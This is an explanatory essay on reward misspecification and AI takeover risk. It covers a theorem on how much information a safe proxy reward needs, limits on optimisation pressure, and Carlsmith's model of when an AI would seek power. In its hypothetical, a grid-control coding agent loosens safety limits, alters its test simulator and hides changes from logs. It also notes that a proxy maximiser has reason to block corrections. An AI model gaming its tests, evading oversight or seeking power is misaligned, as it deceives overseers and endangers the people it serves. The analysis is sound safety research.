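The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's *true reward*, r\*, scores every outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer wants it. Nobody can write r\* down in full, so the agent works from a *proxy reward*, r̂, which might be a formula or a network trained on human ratings. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

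Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network with random settings would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the highest true reward one can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. It roughly represents how things stood before anyone switched on an AI.

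A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen score over its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scene scored highest, which would probably look nothing like a world people could live in. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best true reward one can expect from optimising an objective chosen with no information. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it.

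Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between the two. This covers more than extinction. If V† is close to V₀, almost any result worse than leaving things alone would qualify. The values are averages, so an agent with a 40 per cent chance of a perfect result and a 60 per cent chance of a worthless one would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

### How much a safe proxy must contain

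The theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The measure is *mutual information*, I(r\*; r̂), the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. The bound is

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ b) / α

The baseline b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent with an uninformed objective would get. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

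D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. In the formula, α is the highest attainability of any outcome.

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion. Then

D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) = 0.5 log₂(500) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98

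Dividing by one billionth gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Marklund and colleagues use a simple case to show where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either good or bad, and the baseline is the share of good ones, here one in a thousand. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which group it will be, so a good outcome must rank first in about half of all the groups. That takes about 4 bits for each of the billion groups. In effect, the designer must supply a long list of good outcomes in case the first ones are out of reach.

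| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a billion | 4.0 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | one in a billion | 9.0 billion bits |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a million | 4.0 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a hundred | 400 bits |

Making the baseline a thousand times smaller only roughly doubles the requirement, but making the best outcome a thousand times easier to attain divides it by a thousand. The alarming numbers therefore depend mainly on how attainable the best outcome is, and Marklund and colleagues offer only an informal guess about this, that a contingency plan would need perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

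### Why a large training corpus may not be enough

Four billion bits is little compared with the amount of data used to train AI. Tice and colleagues trained their fairly small models on about 550 billion tokens, or nearly 18 trillion bits at four characters a token. We can't conclude from this that those models received thousands of times the necessary information.

The mutual information sets a minimum length for the designer's message, but a message can be far longer than the information in it. A file that recorded a million times that Dana prefers coaches to hire cars would contain only one bit about her preferences. Much of a corpus also describes how the world works, which helps an agent predict outcomes but doesn't show which ones people want. What the corpus does reveal about people's wishes matters only if it ends up in the proxy. Human ratings are a slow way to put it there, because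 a choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit. Conveying 4 billion bits would therefore take at least 4 billion choices, unless the selection of pairs also conveyed information.

Marklund and colleagues also consider messages whose length varies with their content, but for 4 billion bits this could lower the minimum average length by only about 33 bits.

On the other hand, people often write about what they want, so a corpus may contain a great deal of information about it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to measure how much of this a particular model has learned, so we can't use it to determine whether today's training falls short.

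### A coding agent that runs a power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software controlling an energy grid. V₀ is the value of running the grid as its engineers do now. An agent that did nothing would preserve that value. An agent that acted at random might cause a few minor disruptions, but even getting a code change accepted would take considerable skill.

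Suppose the agent's proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent now does very well on both measures, but the grid is in danger of a catastrophic blackout.

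The utility could add a penalty for altering the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have found it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Each outcome is a whole future of requests, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and any given one is very unlikely to be attainable.

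### Outcomes that resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learned that a blackout on Monday was bad would have no idea whether a blackout on Tuesday was bad. Any system that has learned the concept of a blackout is much better able to judge the second from the first.

Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula stays the same, except that α becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to attain than a single member.

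That argument depends heavily on how the groups are drawn. Suppose instead that a group contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to

3.98 / 0.63 ≈ 6.3 bits

Neither extreme is realistic, but human concepts seem to me closer to the second. "The power stays on and nobody gets hurt" covers a huge range of physically different futures, and a capable agent could reach one of them in almost any environment. People group outcomes by what matters to them, and these groups don't match the similarities in data and logs that would make outcomes attainable together. This is the weakest step in applying the theorem to real AI systems.

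A model that has learned human concepts may therefore need far less information than the headline number. But it could know what people mean by "safe" without having an objective that uses the concept. The grid agent, for example, could loosen the limits while accurately predicting how the engineers would react. Even an objective that does use the concept may contain errors, and a strong search would tend to exploit them, as with Carlsmith's "schmonesty".

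### Objectives that change and agents that fall short

In the theorem, the designer can't revise the proxy after seeing what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues regard a fixed proxy as clearly worse than one the designer keeps updating. Engineers could correct the agent after it first loosened a limit, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. It could also learn from its environment what people want. An existing safety limit, for instance, is some evidence that an engineer thought it mattered.

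The theorem also rules out that kind of inference, because it assumes that the set of attainable results carries no information about the true reward and that the proxy can't draw on the environment. Updating the proxy would remove this restriction, but it would require the agent to accept the updates. An agent that maximises its current proxy has a reason to prevent later corrections, which is the shutdown problem again. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when updating would avert a catastrophe.

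The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the policy with the very highest proxy reward. Real training never gets there, as Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, emphasise. They split the shortfall between a trained model and the ideal one into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function, estimation error because the training data only partly resembles the world, and optimisation error because training stops before finding the best settings. All three are above zero in practice, so the trained model almost certainly doesn't satisfy its objective exactly.

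Maier and colleagues find this alarming because it adds another gap between what developers intend and what they get, even if they specify the objective perfectly. They expect strong optimisation to widen such gaps until the system's behaviour works against its developers' intentions. But some errors could make a system safer. A grid agent that searched less thoroughly might never find the option of altering the simulator. Estimation error is more worrying because it can lead a model to learn the wrong objective, as happened in CoinRun, and searching further with that objective would not correct the mistake.

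The theorem applies less directly to today's language models. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, stop training early and then deploy them with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they acknowledge that a frozen model doesn't explicitly optimise its training objective once deployed. It might behave as if it did, and they leave the conditions for that to future research. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if a system maximised such an objective, but not whether trained models do so.

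### Just enough optimisation

A second result in the same paper is more encouraging. Marklund and colleagues call it "Goldilocks' Law", because it shows that an agent can do better than nothing if it optimises an imperfect proxy by the right amount. They start with P₀, an even mixture of all the policies that look best to someone with no information. The agent then chooses a new mixture P that maximises

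λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. A small λ keeps the agent close to the starting mixture, and a large one lets it move far away in pursuit of the proxy. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose half of the starting policies are mediocre, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Nearly all the others are good, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.7. One in a million exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

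| Optimisation pressure λ | Probability of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.004% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.63 |
| 13 | 47% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

Moderate pressure shifts the agent from mediocre policies to good ones, and it rarely uses the loophole. With more pressure, it uses the loophole most of the time, although the average proxy reward rises with each row of the table.

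Under the theorem, some proxy and some λ above zero will beat V₀ however few bits the designer can convey, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof constructs a proxy from the true reward plus random noise and shows that optimising slightly for it helps on average, but not how large the benefit is or how much optimisation would end it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

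Developers already do something similar during reinforcement learning, when they often penalise a language model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. Marklund and colleagues count this as one way of limiting optimisation. The analogy is imperfect because a pretrained model, unlike an uninformed policy, has learned a great deal about the world. It could therefore do more harm than a robot lying on the floor, but it has also learned how people usually behave.

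The penalty gives less protection when the pretrained model is already more likely to act harmfully. Raising the chance of a harmful action from one in a million to certainty takes a divergence of about 20 bits, but starting from one in ten takes only about 3.3 bits. Small departures also add up over a long task. An average divergence of 0.02 bits per word comes to 20 bits after a thousand words, so an agent that works for days may be able to behave in ways that would look very unusual in a short reply.

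### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The theorem covers objectives that score outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with *deontological* objectives, which evaluate the agent's actions directly, as imitation learning does when it compares a model's actions with a person's. A power company could score each proposed change to the grid's software by whether an experienced engineer would make it. Loosening a safety limit to improve the outage count would then score badly, even if the count improved. Training on approval of each step, as in MONA, applies a similar idea to agents that plan ahead.

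The drawback is that somebody has to recognise a good action. With an objective about outcomes, a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence depends on such objectives.

The two kinds of objective can also overlap. In the grid example, an outcome includes the logs of what happened, so a reward for outcomes could penalise any log that records a change to the simulator. A strong maximiser would then look for a way to change the simulator without leaving a record. Kovarik and colleagues' version of the hypothesis doesn't exempt goals based on duties, since an agent might also pursue a badly specified duty to an extreme. No theorem here shows that this would end in catastrophe, but a goal isn't proven safe just because it is based on duties rather than outcomes.

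### From a bad objective to loss of control

A blackout could kill many people and still leave the survivors in charge. The engineers could restore the old limits and remove the agent. It takes a further argument to show that a low true reward leads to a permanent loss of control. The theorem can't provide that argument because it represents outcomes only as labels with numbers attached.

Kovarik and colleagues compare testing the argument for extinction to settling a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that dispute, however exact the calculations. Similarly, a model used to test the argument for extinction must have an environment that the agent can take apart, outcomes that represent the death of humanity, and "humans" and "harm" built from simpler parts instead of added as labels. It must also include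 at least one of the ways an agent might escape restrictions. Such a model may be too complicated for anyone to solve, so they suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith asks when an attempt to seize power would make sense to an AI agent. The agent's plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also understand the routes to power well enough to consider them, and care about some outcome far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from stolen computing power, but it wouldn't have time to steal it.

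Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce agents that meet most of these conditions, because companies want AI that can carry out long projects. He sees no strong commercial reason for AI that cares about an unlimited future, though training might produce it by accident. He is less sure that the attempt would be worthwhile overall. The earlier sum, p − c > u, weighed the chance of success against the cost of the attempt and the value of carrying on without it. Carlsmith calls that cost inhibition (I) and that value satisfaction (S). He also counts how much the agent values the power it would gain, which he calls ambition (A), and how much it dislikes trying and failing, which he calls failure aversion (F). His test is then roughly

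p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and go on the run with $10 million. Suppose she values the money at 100, getting caught at −80, having to lie and steal at −10, and her present life at 20. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the theft would be worth 50 − 40 − 10 = 0, less than her present life, so she would keep her job. With a 95 per cent chance, it would be worth 95 − 4 − 10 = 81, so she would steal.

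An objective that scores only outcomes is special because it gives the agent no inhibitions about lying or stealing as such, so I is zero. For example, the grid agent's proxy gave it no reason to avoid altering a simulator.

### When power is easy to take

Carlsmith calls power-seeking *easy* when an attempt is highly likely to succeed, and *non-easy* when success is possible but far from assured. When it's easy, the agent can almost ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many easy routes, it can probably also find one that avoids whatever it objects to doing. Its choice then depends on whether it considers having power better than the best alternative. Even a slight preference for having power could be enough for the agent to seek it, so this case doesn't need the strong form of instrumental convergence that Thorstad considers unproven.

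Even then, an objection to escaping human control will still restrain an agent, because every takeover plan involves escaping that control. An objection to lying is less reliable, since the agent may find a takeover plan without lies.

If power isn't easy to take, all the other terms matter, and developers can work on each. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides option control into blocking routes to power and changing incentives in other ways, such as making good behaviour more rewarding for the AI. Blocking a route lowers p, while making good behaviour more rewarding raises S. Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty with blocking routes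 is that advanced AI might use strategies people couldn't have thought of.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence could take over by itself if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. Slightly weaker AI systems would already be widespread, and they could help to secure its computers and watch its behaviour. Relying on them creates a different danger, because several might seize power together, or each might stop obeying people on its own. He therefore expects that people will probably come to depend on AI systems not choosing to take power, or on continual efforts to stop them from taking it.

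Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that taking power by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He considers sandbox escapes and attacks on companies a serious concern, but doubts that they are early signs of AI that will overthrow governments militarily. He thinks poorly controlled AI in military use is already a large threat, and one that national security officials are more likely to take seriously. If he is right, p will stay low for a long time, and a well-informed agent making these calculations would behave.

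### Bids for power that could not succeed

That reassurance depends on the agent judging its chances correctly. Suppose an AI has the same values as the employee and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but believes its chance is 95 per cent. It makes the attempt because it calculates an expected value of 81, when the expected value at the true odds is about −90.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that AIs may make misguided bids for power before they make rational ones. He points out that AI abilities are uneven. A model can become very good at hacking, where it is easy to check whether an attack worked, while remaining poor at judging whether the attack contributes to a larger plan. It could then skillfully carry out dangerous steps in a bid for power that had no plausible chance of success.

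Taylor also thinks that a model might seek power without seeing it as a means to something else. It could learn to do so by playing a power-hungry character from its training data, or reinforcement learning could strengthen power-seeking as a habit. Neither route requires a lasting goal that power would serve, so this danger doesn't depend on every step of the argument from competence to instrumental convergence. The catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe, by contrast, come from extraordinary competence, and their theorem doesn't cover an agent that carries out the parts of a plan very well but can't put them together.

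The Hugging Face agents showed a similar unevenness when they put so much skill into fooling a check that didn't exist. The incident shows that an agent can be much better at carrying out an attack than at judging whether the attack is worth making. It doesn't show that models will make doomed bids for power, because these agents weren't trying to take over anything. Bad judgement can also make an agent too cautious, and an early failure might warn people in time to prevent a more competent attempt. The damage from that failure would depend on what the agent could reach. A coding agent with access to a power grid could cause a blackout while pursuing a plan that would never have given it lasting control.

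Taylor concludes that developers should put more effort into option control, which might also prepare them for later agents with better judgement. Among the forms of option control, taking away an agent's access to the grid suits his problem better than offers or threats, because it works however badly the agent reasons. Offers and threats influence only an agent that can weigh them sensibly, and one that wildly overestimates its chances may ignore both.
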